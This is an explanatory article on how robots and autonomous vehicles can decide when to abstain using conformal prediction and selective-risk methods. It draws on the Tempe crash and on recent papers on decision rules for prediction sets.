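# When autonomous systems should decline to act: abstention rules built on conformal prediction

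## What does it mean for a robot or a vehicle to abstain?

An autonomous machine abstains when one of its modules, such as the classifier that labels objects in a camera image or the planner that picks the next movement, hands a case to a fallback instead of carrying out its own preferred output. The fallback may be a stop, a question to a person or a simpler controller. Engineers build abstention into robots and vehicles because a learned model's wrong outputs look like its right ones, and because a wrong label can cause a collision in a machine that moves. Research on when a classifier should withhold its answer goes back to the 1950s. Conformal prediction, a newer family of statistical methods, converts a model's raw scores into a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses. An abstention rule can use that set to determine whether the machine acts.

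A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved the kind of situation abstention rules are meant for. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead. According to the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the vehicle's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labeled her a vehicle. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", the class for unknown objects. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed, so after each switch it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label held for longer, it predicted that she would travel along the neighboring lane. Neither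 prediction put her in front of the car. The switching had no effect on the car's speed, although a human driver might have taken it as a reason to ease off the accelerator.

The system then abstained, but the abstention was badly arranged. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected a bicycle squarely in the car's path and classed the situation as an emergency. Uber's design then held back the brakes for one second, which the company called action suppression, so that the software could verify the hazard and compute another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The operator got no alert when the delay began, and she had been looking away from the road until about then. The car covered roughly 60 feet during the delay. It struck the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

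A photo-sorting program can return "don't know" without changing anything, but a car has no neutral output, because it keeps moving if its software withholds a braking command. The effect of abstaining therefore depends on which output the module withholds and what happens instead.

The mildest fallback is to slow down, which keeps the trip going and gives the sensors more time. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle that slows or stops when dense fog or heavy rain degrades its visual input. Stopping is more drastic and can cause harm, depending on where the vehicle stops. A machine can also gather more evidence before acting. A robot arm can move its camera to a second viewpoint, while a car mostly gets new views by driving closer to the thing it cannot identify. The machine can also hand the decision to another system. Rabanser mentions passing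 a hard case to a more powerful model, but robots and vehicles often switch to a simpler controller that can do less but whose behavior engineers can check beforehand.

Asking a person for help is the fallback people think of first, and it depends heavily on timing. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a driving network that disengages in advance and alerts the human driver, "hopefully not sleeping at that time". Uber's software did something similar in predictable cases, such as when the vehicle was about to leave its mapped area. An early alert told the operator to take control, and if the operator did not, a second alert sounded and the vehicle began to slow. In the Tempe crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to do anything useful.

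### A predictor and a selector

Selective prediction is the general theory of such choices. It uses a predictor f, which gives an answer for every input x, and a selector g, which outputs 1 or 0 for the same input. If g(x) = 1, the system uses the answer f(x), and if g(x) = 0, it returns "don't know" and the fallback takes over. The selector usually outputs 1 when a confidence score reaches a threshold.

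Two numbers describe how such a pair performs. The acting rate is the share of inputs on which the system acts. The selective risk is the error rate, or more generally the average loss, on those inputs. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 frames and gets 70 wrong. A selector lets 800 of the labels through, and 16 of those are wrong. The acting rate is 80% and the selective risk is 2%, compared with an error rate of 7% without the selector. Of the 200 frames that went to the fallback, 54 would have been errors. The other 146 were false alarms, where acting would have succeeded.

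The oldest rule for setting the threshold for acting comes from Chow. *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 work with the idea of a reject option. Suppose a correct action has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a fixed loss c. If the top answer is right with probability p, the expected loss from acting is 1 − p, so the system should act when 1 − p is at most c, or equivalently when p is at least 1 − c. If an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.9.

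The rule is optimal given the costs and the probability p, but both are hard to obtain on the road. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone can set meaningful costs for disengaging an autopilot. The Tempe crash supports their doubt, since the harm from a one-second delay depends entirely on what is in front of the car. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead let the user set a tolerable error rate, then search for the threshold that meets it while letting the system act as often as possible. The rule also needs p to be the true probability of being right, which a neural network does not provide.

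*SelectiveNet*, also by Geifman and El-Yaniv, trains a predictor and a selector together in one network, for an acting rate that the user sets beforehand. It takes less work to keep an already trained predictor unchanged and build the selector from its outputs.

### Why the top probability makes a poor selector by itself

Those numbers come from the softmax function. A classifier's last layer gives each label a raw score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax doesn't guarantee that the largest of them is the p in Chow's rule, although it looks like it. Because the numbers must add up to one, softmax splits a full unit of "probability" among the labels even when the object fits none of them.

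Rabanser notes that the top softmax value tends to be overconfident on ambiguous, hard or unrecognizable inputs, which a selector is meant to catch. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a paper on extracting medical terms from text, summarizes work by Pearce and colleagues on how this happens. Inputs unlike the training data can land in regions where the network extrapolates with high confidence. Sometimes the top value saturates at exactly 1.0 for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and then no threshold can separate them.

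*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes a further weakness of the softmax score, the probability a network gives its top class. The image classifier ViT-B/16 represents each picture as 768 numbers just before its last layer. Around any given picture, small changes to these numbers affect the softmax score, to a first approximation, along only one direction of the 768-dimensional space. A picture can therefore be quite untypical of its assigned class and still get a high score. Shin and Kim measure how far the picture lies from correctly classified training pictures of the same class, in the directions that the main class differences do not already account for, and combine that distance with the softmax score. In 382 of 385 pairings of a network with changed test conditions, the combined score ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as softmax alone.

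The softmax score is still useful. Shin and Kim's gains were small where the original score already ranked answers well, and they still call it the standard baseline. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, against a method that runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. When the system acted on 60% of the images, it was wrong on 10% of them using the softmax score and on more than 20% using the other method. Softmax scores can also be underconfident. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tested more than 20 adjustments of the raw scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers. Some classifiers' original scores were very poor at identifying errors, a problem related to underconfidence. After adjustment, classifiers of similar accuracy did about equally well.

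Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that a confidence score rank inputs sensibly, and softmax scores often do. However, the error rate among inputs that score above 0.9 can't be read from the scores themselves. Recalibration can bring the scores closer to true frequencies, but as Rabanser points out, any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores also preserves every mistake in that order. Estimating the error rate for a threshold requires checking the scores against labeled examples that the model has not seen.

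### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes that check and comes with a proof. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it requires no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the distribution of the data. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, named for the split between training data and calibration data. The following steps summarize how *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it.

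1. Train the model and leave it fixed. Set aside n labeled examples that played no part in training. They form the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that grows as an answer fits the model's output less well. For a classifier the simplest choice is one minus the softmax probability of the label in question.
3. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration example, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
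4. Choose a miscoverage level α, the largest acceptable share of sets that miss the true answer. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. For a new input, score every possible label and keep each one whose score does not exceed the threshold. The labels that remain are the prediction set.

With a calibration set of 19 examples and α = 0.10, the rank is 20 × 0.90 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.70, a label stays in the set when one minus its probability is at most 0.70, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. Here is what the rule does with four invented frames from a road camera.

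| Frame | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Other | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.37 | vehicle, other |
| B | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | vehicle |
| C | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | vehicle |
| D | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | empty |

Frame A resembles the situation in Tempe, except that the uncertainty is now visible because the set keeps both labels instead of only the one currently ahead. Frame B gives a singleton, a set with exactly one label, as one would hope. Frame C also gives a singleton, even though its leading label has a probability of only 0.40, because no other label reaches 0.30. A singleton therefore does not necessarily mean high confidence in the ordinary sense. In frame D, no label qualifies, so the set is empty. The method produces only these sets, so a separate rule is needed to turn them into actions, such as whether the car should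 brake for frame A.

The proof uses counting and does not assume that the model is accurate. The score of the new example's true label and the 19 calibration scores make 20 scores in total. If the new example is of the same kind as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order (leaving ties aside). The prediction set includes the true label when its score takes one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18 in 20, or 90%. In general, the probability is at least 1 − α, and without ties it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1).

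The same calculation sets a minimum amount of calibration data. With 19 examples and α = 0.01, the rank is 20, but there are only 19 scores. The threshold is then infinite and every set contains every label, which is safe but useless. A rate of 99% requires at least 99 calibration examples.

The method also works for continuous quantities, such as the distances and positions a planner uses, as well as class labels. For these quantities, the score can be the size of the prediction error divided by the model's estimate of its uncertainty. The prediction set is then an interval around the predicted value. It extends on each side by the threshold times the estimated uncertainty, so it is wider where that uncertainty is larger.

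### What the guarantee averages over

In the proof, "of the same kind" means that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, so reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates state the theorem for independent draws from one fixed distribution, which meet this condition. Frames from a drive are generally not exchangeable. Successive frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames from one street hold far less information than 1,000 separate scenes. A calibration set from dry afternoons is also a poor guide to wet nights, which is a case of distribution shift. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) criticizes earlier abstention methods with guarantees for assuming independent data from a fixed distribution. Its method, tested on language models, keeps adjusting the threshold in response to feedback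 on the answers given.

Even where exchangeability holds, the 90% guarantee is an average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, the guarantee still holds. Similarly, if 90% of the scenes a car encounters are in daytime and the rest are at night, its prediction sets could meet the guarantee while missing the true label in every night scene. A guarantee for each input would rule this out, but no method can provide one in the most general case.

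The simple score from the worked example gives the smallest sets on average, but those sets tend to miss the true label too often in hard subgroups and too rarely in easy ones. A score that adds up the label probabilities, from the most likely label down to the true one, partly corrects this by spreading the misses more evenly. Calibrating separately for day and night also helps, because the guarantee then holds within each, provided each has a large enough calibration set of its own.

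The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, and a small set can land well above or below it. Once an engineer has collected 19 examples and fixed the threshold, the long-run share of prediction sets that contain the truth is fixed too, but it may not be 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this share, which for 19 scores and α = 0.10 is a Beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2 and a mean of 90%. About 42% of such calibration sets produce a share below 90%, and about 8% produce a share below 80%. With 1,000 examples the share typically lies between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that size as a rough guide.

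The guarantee therefore does not apply to the single scene in front of the car, where the true label is either in the set or not. If the softmax scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the sets get larger. Purely random scores would produce random collections of labels, large enough to contain the true one 90% of the time. But if the network gives a pedestrian a 0.97 probability of being a vehicle, the set is a singleton with the wrong label. The guarantee allows for such cases, up to one in ten on average, and the system cannot identify them from the set alone. The 90% figure also does not determine how often the system errs when it acts on a singleton.

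The word "coverage" can cause this confusion because it has two meanings. In selective prediction, including Geifman and El-Yaniv's work, it is the share of inputs on which the system acts. In conformal prediction, it is the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true answer. Rabanser's thesis uses both senses within a few pages. If a system acts on 60 of 100 frames and its prediction sets contain the true label for 90 of them, its coverage is 60% in the first sense and 90% in the second. From here on, "coverage" has only the conformal sense, and "acting rate" means the share of inputs on which the system acts.

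## How does a prediction set become a decision to act or to decline?

Some rules for turning a prediction set into a decision only count the labels in it, while others compare how bad each available action would be if each label were true. The two kinds of rule can lead to different decisions for the same set. Suppose a road camera's classifier gives an object ahead a probability of 0.62 for pedestrian, 0.31 for cyclist and 0.07 for road sign. With the probability threshold of 0.30 from the earlier example, the prediction set is {pedestrian, cyclist}.

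### Acting only on a singleton

The simplest rule is to act only when exactly one label remains:

act if |C(x)| = 1

Here C(x) is the prediction set for input x, and |C(x)| is the number of labels in it. The set above has two labels, so the system abstains. KnowNo, a method for robots that plan in ordinary language, likewise asks a person for help when several options remain. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, show that for two-label problems the rule is a form of the reject option that goes back to Chow.

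*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when the simple score from the worked example produces a singleton. With a conformal threshold of q̂, the set includes every label whose probability is at least τ = 1 − q̂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the largest and second-largest label probabilities. The set is a singleton exactly when p₁ ≥ τ and p₂ < τ. It has two or more labels if p₂ ≥ τ, and it is empty if p₁ < τ.

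In the example, τ = 0.30 admits both pedestrian and cyclist. Any τ above 0.31 and up to 0.62 would give the singleton {pedestrian}, and any higher τ would give an empty set. Accepting a higher miscoverage level α raises τ, so the system at first acts more often because second-placed labels drop out. If α keeps rising, the leading labels start to drop out too, and abstentions increase again. The range of α values within which the system acts is different for each input.

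The threshold also limits the size of the set. Every label in it has a probability of at least τ, and the probabilities add up to one, so the set can have at most 1/(1 − q̂) labels, rounded down. For q̂ = 0.70, the limit is three. Once τ exceeds 0.5, no set can have more than one label, so every abstention under the singleton rule comes from an empty set.

Wang and colleagues' tests include such a case. They had three language models debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds, averaged the probabilities the models stated, and built prediction sets from the averages. For mathematics questions at α = 0.10, q̂ was 0.126 after the last round, so an answer needed a probability of at least 0.874 to enter the set. The average set had 0.98 members, so about 2% of the sets were empty. At the other extreme, for law questions at α = 0.05, q̂ was 0.997 and the average set kept 6.91 of the ten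 answers.

### Why an empty set is not certainty

Under the rule "abstain if the set has more than one label", the system will act on an empty set. Using set size as a measure of uncertainty causes the same problem, because an empty set then counts as less uncertain than a set with one label. Yet only an empty set is certain to be wrong, as Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out, because it cannot contain the true label.

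An empty prediction set can be a sign of novelty, meaning that the input resembles none of the known classes, and a two-label set can be a sign of ambiguity. When there are more than two labels, ambiguity can also produce an empty set. Frame D in the earlier table got an empty set because the classifier could not choose among four familiar labels.

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, list three causes of empty sets: a loose error level, classes that are easy to tell apart, and anomalous inputs that fit no class. The first two can produce an empty set for an ordinary input. In the mathematics test, a question whose leading answer had a probability of 0.85 would have received an empty set. An empty set may therefore mean a strange object on the road or a pedestrian who is slightly harder to identify than most.

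Sadinle and colleagues offer two ways to eliminate empty sets. The first inserts the label that an ordinary classifier would choose. Coverage cannot fall, because adding a label never removes the true one, but this method suits an abstention rule poorly. Frame D would become the singleton {vehicle}, and the car would act on a label with a probability of only 0.28. The second gradually lowers the thresholds until no set is empty, which can leave several competing labels in a set that was empty before. Sadinle and colleagues recommend this method where finding ambiguous cases matters. A system that uses neither method should explicitly send empty sets to the fallback, as Wang and colleagues do with a full manual review.

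### Larger sets and a second threshold

A more permissive rule allows some ambiguity:

act if 1 ≤ |C(x)| < k

With k = 2 this is the singleton rule. With k = 3 the system would act on {pedestrian, cyclist}, either using the leading label or passing both labels to a planner that can handle two possibilities. The lower limit of 1 prevents the system from acting on an empty set.

Set size is a crude guide to danger. The sets {pedestrian, cyclist} and {pedestrian, plastic bag} both have two members, but only the second leaves doubt about whether to brake. Set size also depends on how finely the designers divided the labels. If they replace "vehicle" with "car", "van" and "truck", a set can grow from one label to three without changing what the autonomous car should do.

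A stricter rule adds a separate confidence threshold t:

act if |C(x)| = 1 and p₁ ≥ t

With t = 0.60 the system abstains on frame C, the weak singleton in the earlier table, and still acts on frame B. The second condition matters only if t is higher than τ, because every singleton already has a leading probability of at least τ. It can add more if the confidence score uses information besides that probability, such as Shin and Kim's distance from the training pictures.

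In Wang and colleagues' tests, prediction sets added little when used only to choose between acting and abstaining. The models ended up unanimous and wrong on 586 questions. At α = 0.05, the prediction set had more than one member in 81.9% of these cases. A plain rule that acted only when the leading probability was at least 0.95 would have declined 79.4% of them. The plain rule also caused fewer needless abstentions, declining 26.8% of the questions on which the models were unanimous and right, compared with 31.9% for the sets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simple thresholds are competitive. The set also provides a coverage guarantee and a list of the remaining candidates, but a rule that only counts the candidates makes no use of which ones they are.

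### One action for every label

The next rule uses the list. For each label y, the designers write down the set A(y) of acceptable actions. The system then looks for an action that is acceptable for every label in the prediction set:

act if the sets A(y), for all y in C(x), have at least one action in common

In the example, the car should brake whether a pedestrian or a cyclist is in the lane, so it brakes at once without determining which is ahead. Under the singleton rule it would have abstained. If its fallback had then been to ask a person or to wait for more evidence, as at Tempe, it would have lost time on a distinction that didn't affect what it should do.

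Whenever the prediction set contains the true label, the chosen action is acceptable for that label. The coverage guarantee therefore means that the system takes an unacceptable action on at most a share α of all inputs on average, provided the lists of acceptable actions are right. Empty sets again need separate treatment, because every action counts as acceptable for all the labels in an empty set, and a literal implementation could choose any of them.

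Now suppose the set is {pedestrian, plastic bag} and a truck is following closely. The car should brake hard for a pedestrian but keep its speed for a drifting bag, because hard braking could cause a rear-end collision. No action is on both lists, so the system abstains. If there is enough distance, slowing gently might be acceptable for both labels, and adding it to both lists would let the car act. Otherwise the rule provides no way to choose between braking and keeping speed, because the lists don't record that hitting a pedestrian is plainly worse than braking for a bag.

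### The smallest worst-case loss

Numerical losses can. Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from taking action a when the true label is y. The worst-case rule considers each action in turn, finds its largest loss over the labels in the set, and selects the action for which that loss is smallest:

choose the action a that minimizes max ℓ(a, y) over y in C(x)

Suppose that keeping speed has a loss of 100 for a pedestrian and 0 for a bag, while hard braking has a loss of 2 for a pedestrian and 8 for a bag. The worst-case loss is 100 for keeping speed and 8 for braking, so the car brakes. A designer can also include a form of abstention, such as stopping or asking a person, as one of the actions and assign it a loss. The system abstains when that action has the lowest worst-case loss, so raising the loss makes it abstain less often.

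*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) justifies the rule theoretically. It states the rule in terms of utilities, where higher is better, so the rule selects the action with the highest minimum utility across the labels in the set. One of the paper's tests uses chest X-rays with four possible labels and four actions, and "additional testing" serves as abstention. If the set is {normal, COVID-19}, taking no action has a utility of 10 for a normal patient and 0 for one with COVID-19. The corresponding utilities are 2 and 10 for quarantine, 2 and 3 for antibiotics, and 4 and 8 for additional testing. Testing has the highest minimum, so the doctor orders more tests. If the set is {normal}, the doctor takes no action.

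The justification applies to decision makers who want a guarantee about nearly every case, not just a good average. Each decision comes with a utility level that the actual utility must reach with probability at least 1 − α. Kiyani and colleagues want these levels to be as high as possible on average, a goal related to "value at risk" in finance. They prove that if the decision maker knows only the prediction set and its coverage guarantee, and α is below 0.5, the worst-case rule is the best policy against the least favorable data distribution consistent with that guarantee. They also prove that, for this goal, even someone who knew the full data distribution could do no better than to apply the worst-case rule to suitably designed prediction sets.

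Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds such sets from a trained model's probabilities and the table of utilities. The X-ray test compared it with a policy that recalibrates the model's probabilities and then maximizes expected utility. That policy chose no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration reduced the share to below 10% at α = 0.02, and average utility fell by less than 5%. The loss of utility evidently depends on the problem. In a second test, on film recommendations, the algorithm made 75% fewer recommendations of films that the user had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, but average utility fell by 15%.

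### Losses outside the set

The worst-case rule ignores labels outside the set, although the true label may be one of them in up to a fraction α of cases. That is acceptable if the goal is a guarantee for the remaining cases, but if the goal is low average loss, a rare catastrophe outside the set can contribute more to that average than all the outcomes inside it.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, take up this second problem. For a given set and action, they consider every probability distribution that puts at least 1 − α on the set, and find the highest expected loss that any of them can produce. The least favorable distribution puts 1 − α on the worst label inside the set and α on the worst label outside it, if the outside label is worse. This gives a short formula:

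L(a) = in(a) + α × max(0, out(a) − in(a))

Here in(a) is the largest loss from action a inside the set, and out(a) is the largest loss outside it. The optimal policy picks the action with the smallest L(a). When α = 0, this policy is the ordinary worst-case rule. The proof assumes a coverage guarantee for each input separately, which ordinary conformal sets don't provide, so Wang and Dobriban use experiments to show that the rule still helps with those sets.

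In one experiment, Wang and Dobriban built what they call a toy version of autonomous driving from still images in BDD100K, a driving dataset. Each image has one of eight possible labels, depending on whether a person or vehicle is close ahead, whether a vehicle is close on the left, and whether one is close on the right. The researchers ran an off-the-shelf object detector on each image, converted its confidence in each region into a probability, and multiplied the three probabilities as if they were independent.

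The actions are to keep going, swerve left, swerve right or stop. A collision has a loss of 60. A swerve has a loss of 3, plus 2 if the road ahead was clear. Stopping has a loss of 6 if the road was clear and 2 if it was blocked. Suppose the prediction set has two labels, one with everything clear and one with only the road ahead blocked. At α = 0.05, the formula gives the following losses.

| Action | All clear | Blocked ahead | Worst inside the set | Worst outside the set | L(a) |
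|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Swerve left or right | 5 | 3 | 5 | 65 | 8 |
| Stop | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the ordinary worst-case rule the car swerves, because swerving has a loss of 5 and stopping has a loss of 6. Both labels in the set describe a clear side lane, so the rule ignores the chance that a vehicle is there. Wang and Dobriban's rule adds 60α to the loss from swerving, so the car stops if α is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. The car can stop even when the set contains only the all-clear label. Keeping going then has a loss of 60α and stopping has a loss of 6, so the car stops if α is above 0.10.

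The full method chooses the action and also builds its prediction sets to suit the losses. In the experiment, averaged over 20 random splits of the data, it matched or beat all the alternatives on both guaranteed worst-case loss and actual average loss at every α tested. When Wang and Dobriban applied both rules to the same standard conformal sets, theirs did better once α reached 0.03. The average loss of Risk-Averse Calibration began to rise at about the same α. The new method also made fewer choices that led to a collision than Risk-Averse Calibration.

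The results are stronger evidence for the formula than for any way of driving. The images are still, so no action affects what the camera sees next. In this setup, stopping never causes a collision and its loss is never more than a tenth of a collision's, which favors any rule that stops more often. The size of the losses also matters. When Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test, the two rules performed almost identically on standard conformal sets with the original losses. A clear advantage appeared when they multiplied the losses for serious mistakes by ten.

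### What worst-case reasoning gives up

Neither version of the worst-case rule weights the labels in the set by probability, so a label that barely passes the threshold counts as much as one that is almost certain. This matters most when α is very small, because τ is then low and unlikely labels enter the set. Suppose the losses in the pedestrian and plastic bag example stay the same, but the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98 and the threshold is 0.01. Both labels are in the set, so the car brakes hard with a truck behind it. If the probabilities are accurate, the object is a bag in 98% of such cases, and braking has an expected loss of about 7.9, compared with 2.0 for keeping speed.

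The probabilities determine which labels enter the set, and both Risk-Averse Calibration and Wang and Dobriban's method use them to design it. Once the set exists, the decision no longer depends on them. Whether that is a weakness depends on how much one trusts the classifier. With these losses, hard braking has the lower expected loss when the true probability of a pedestrian is above about 7.5%. An engineer who is confident that 0.02 is accurate to within a factor of three should let the car keep its speed, but one who suspects that the network sometimes outputs 0.02 when the true figure is 0.10 has a reason to brake.

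## What is guaranteed about the cases in which the system acts?

Suppose a car acts only on singletons, and its prediction sets contain the true label 90% of the time. The car may still be right in fewer than 90% of the cases in which it acts, because the 90% is measured over all inputs, including those that go to the fallback. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give an extreme example with two labels. If 90% of the sets contain both labels and the other 10% contain only the wrong one, coverage is 90% and every singleton is wrong.

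Mehrtens and colleagues found several papers that kept only the singletons to raise a classifier's accuracy. In their test on images of seven skin conditions, singletons were correct more often than the coverage target required. They attribute this to the network's confidence scores and point out that conformal prediction neither guarantees nor controls it. Singletons have done much worse on other data. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which, at α = 0.01, more than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active" were wrong.

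### An upper limit for the singleton rule

The miscoverage level does limit the selective risk, but only in combination with the acting rate. A wrong singleton is one kind of set that misses the true label, so wrong singletons cannot be more common than misses:

P(singleton and wrong) ≤ P(set misses the true label) ≤ α

The selective risk is the share of singletons that are wrong. Dividing by the acting rate, which is P(singleton), gives

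selective risk ≤ α / acting rate

Suppose the car meets 1,000 scenes at α = 0.10, and 400 of them produce singletons. On average, up to 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the true label. All 100 misses could fall among the singletons, which would make the car wrong in 25% of the cases in which it acts. If only 100 scenes produced singletons, the car could be wrong every time it acted.

Empty sets lower the limit, because each one counts as a miss and leaves fewer for the singletons. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that for two labels the error rate of the singletons is exactly α minus the share of empty sets, divided by the share of singletons. If 40 of the 1,000 sets are empty, 60 of the 100 misses remain for the 400 singletons, an error rate of 15%. The formula is exact because a set with both labels can't miss. With three or more labels the larger sets can miss too, so the singletons'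 error rate may be lower than the formula gives. The formula also assumes a miss rate of exactly α. With one fixed calibration set the miss rate varies around α, and for this case Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give a formula that holds with high probability.

An engineer who wants at most 2% errors among the accepted cases at an acting rate of 40% might therefore set α to 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. But a smaller α enlarges the sets, which typically leaves fewer singletons, so the acting rate falls and the limit on the error rate rises again. Seeking a guarantee for the accepted cases themselves is more direct.

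### Why selection breaks exchangeability

The proof behind split conformal prediction requires the new score to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. This no longer holds when we consider only scenes that produce singletons, because the calibration set still includes foggy and crowded scenes that would have gone to the fallback. The new score may tend to rank low if confident predictions are usually right, or high if the network makes its worst mistakes confidently. Jin and Ren found both effects in their tests, where ordinary prediction sets missed the truth too often for some kinds of selected cases and too rarely for others.

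The natural fix is to compare the new scene only with calibration scenes that the system would also have accepted. Whether this works depends on how the acceptance rule was chosen. If an engineer looks at the calibration labels and sets the threshold just high enough to exclude the worst errors, the errors on the remaining calibration scenes will understate the errors on the scenes the car later accepts.

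### Selective Conformal Risk Control

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, build a procedure around this repair. It has an acceptance threshold λ₁, which determines whether the system abstains, and a set threshold λ₂, which determines the prediction set for an accepted input:

abstain if g(x) < 1 − λ₁

otherwise keep every label whose probability is at least 1 − λ₂

Here g(x) is a confidence score, such as the top softmax value or the gap between the two highest probabilities. The user chooses a minimum acting rate ξ and a maximum average loss α among the accepted inputs. The loss can be 1 when the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. A graded loss also works if it stays between 0 and 1 and never rises when the set grows.

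The procedure pools the confidence scores of the n calibration inputs and the new input. It then sets the acceptance threshold to the strictest value that at least a share ξ of these n + 1 inputs pass. This rule is symmetric. It uses no labels and treats the new input like all the others, so shuffling the inputs doesn't change which of them it accepts.

Xu and colleagues prove that if the n + 1 examples are exchangeable and the selection rule is symmetric, the accepted examples are exchangeable with one another. In the proof, they shuffle only the accepted examples. The shuffled dataset is as likely as the original because the examples are exchangeable, and the symmetric rule accepts the same positions in both. Every ordering of the accepted examples is therefore equally likely.

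The counting argument now applies within the accepted group. If the rule accepts m calibration examples, the procedure chooses the smallest λ₂ for which their total loss is at most (m + 1)α − 1. For m = 500 and α = 0.10, this limit is 49.1, so the sets may miss the true label in at most 49 of the 500 examples. (The paper's formula rounds (m + 1)α up before subtracting one. That would permit 50 misses and an expected miss rate of up to 51 in 501, slightly over 10%, so an implementation should round down.) The procedure then guarantees that the system accepts at least a share ξ of inputs, and that the average loss on accepted inputs is at most α.

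This version, called transductive, must recompute its thresholds for every new input. The inductive version computes both thresholds once, from the calibration set alone, and reuses them. It requires independent examples and adds safety margins for estimation error. In return, its limit on the loss holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, where the user picks the failure probability δ.

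Xu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and on more than 35,000 retinal images that clinicians had graded for diabetic eye disease. Over 100 repetitions, both versions met their targets and performed almost identically. Accepted inputs had much smaller prediction sets than rejected ones, but accepting inputs at random did not produce this difference. With a minimum acting rate of 70%, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the inductive version had an average loss of 9.6% and an average set size of 2.45 labels on CIFAR-10. Lowering δ to 0.01 barely changed either figure.

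That 9.6% is closer to the target than it should be under the inductive rule. With 10,000 calibration images, the margins in the published proof would keep the loss on accepted calibration images at or below about 7.7%. The experiments apparently used smaller margins, so they are stronger evidence for the general approach than for the rule as proved.

The average set size of 2.45 labels matters more for a car. The guarantee concerns whether the set contains the true label, and many accepted inputs still have several candidate labels. If the car also abstains on those inputs, it makes a second selection, and the guarantee no longer applies to the inputs that remain. The worst-case rule from the previous section avoids this by choosing an action for every accepted set. But if stopping is one of the actions, the guarantee covers the accepted scenes as a whole, not specifically those in which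 the car keeps moving.

### Prediction sets for selected cases

Jin and Ren's method, called JOMI, handles a wider range of selection rules, including the singleton rule. It swaps the selected new input with each calibration example in turn and runs the selection rule again. If the rule also selects the calibration example in its new role, that example joins a reference set. JOMI computes the conformal threshold from the reference set alone, and guarantees that

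P(the set contains the true label, given that the rule selected the input) ≥ 1 − α

The selection rule may be complicated, but it must not depend on the order of the calibration examples.

Under the singleton rule, the system selects scenes whose ordinary prediction set contains exactly one label, and JOMI then builds a new set for each of them. The new set may be larger, so a scene that first produced {vehicle} might now get {vehicle, other}. The larger set is a sign to the engineer that singletons of this kind are wrong too often for the chosen α, but the car still needs a rule for acting on two labels.

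Jin and Ren's results also suggest that the transductive recomputation is often unnecessary. If the acceptance threshold is a fixed quantile of the calibration confidence scores, computed without the new input, then swapping an accepted new input with an accepted calibration input does not change the threshold, because both scores lie above it. The reference set is then the accepted calibration examples, and the coverage guarantee for selected inputs still holds, so a symmetric rule is sufficient for a valid guarantee but not necessary.

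Other methods control the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected cases in a batch whose sets miss the true label. This suits a laboratory that screens thousands of compounds at once much better than it suits a car. Jin and Ren point out that with a single test case, the false coverage rate is the probability that the rule selects the case and its set misses the true label. Any ordinary conformal method already keeps that probability below α. The car that was wrong in 25% of its actions would meet this guarantee, since its 100 errors are only 10% of all scenes.

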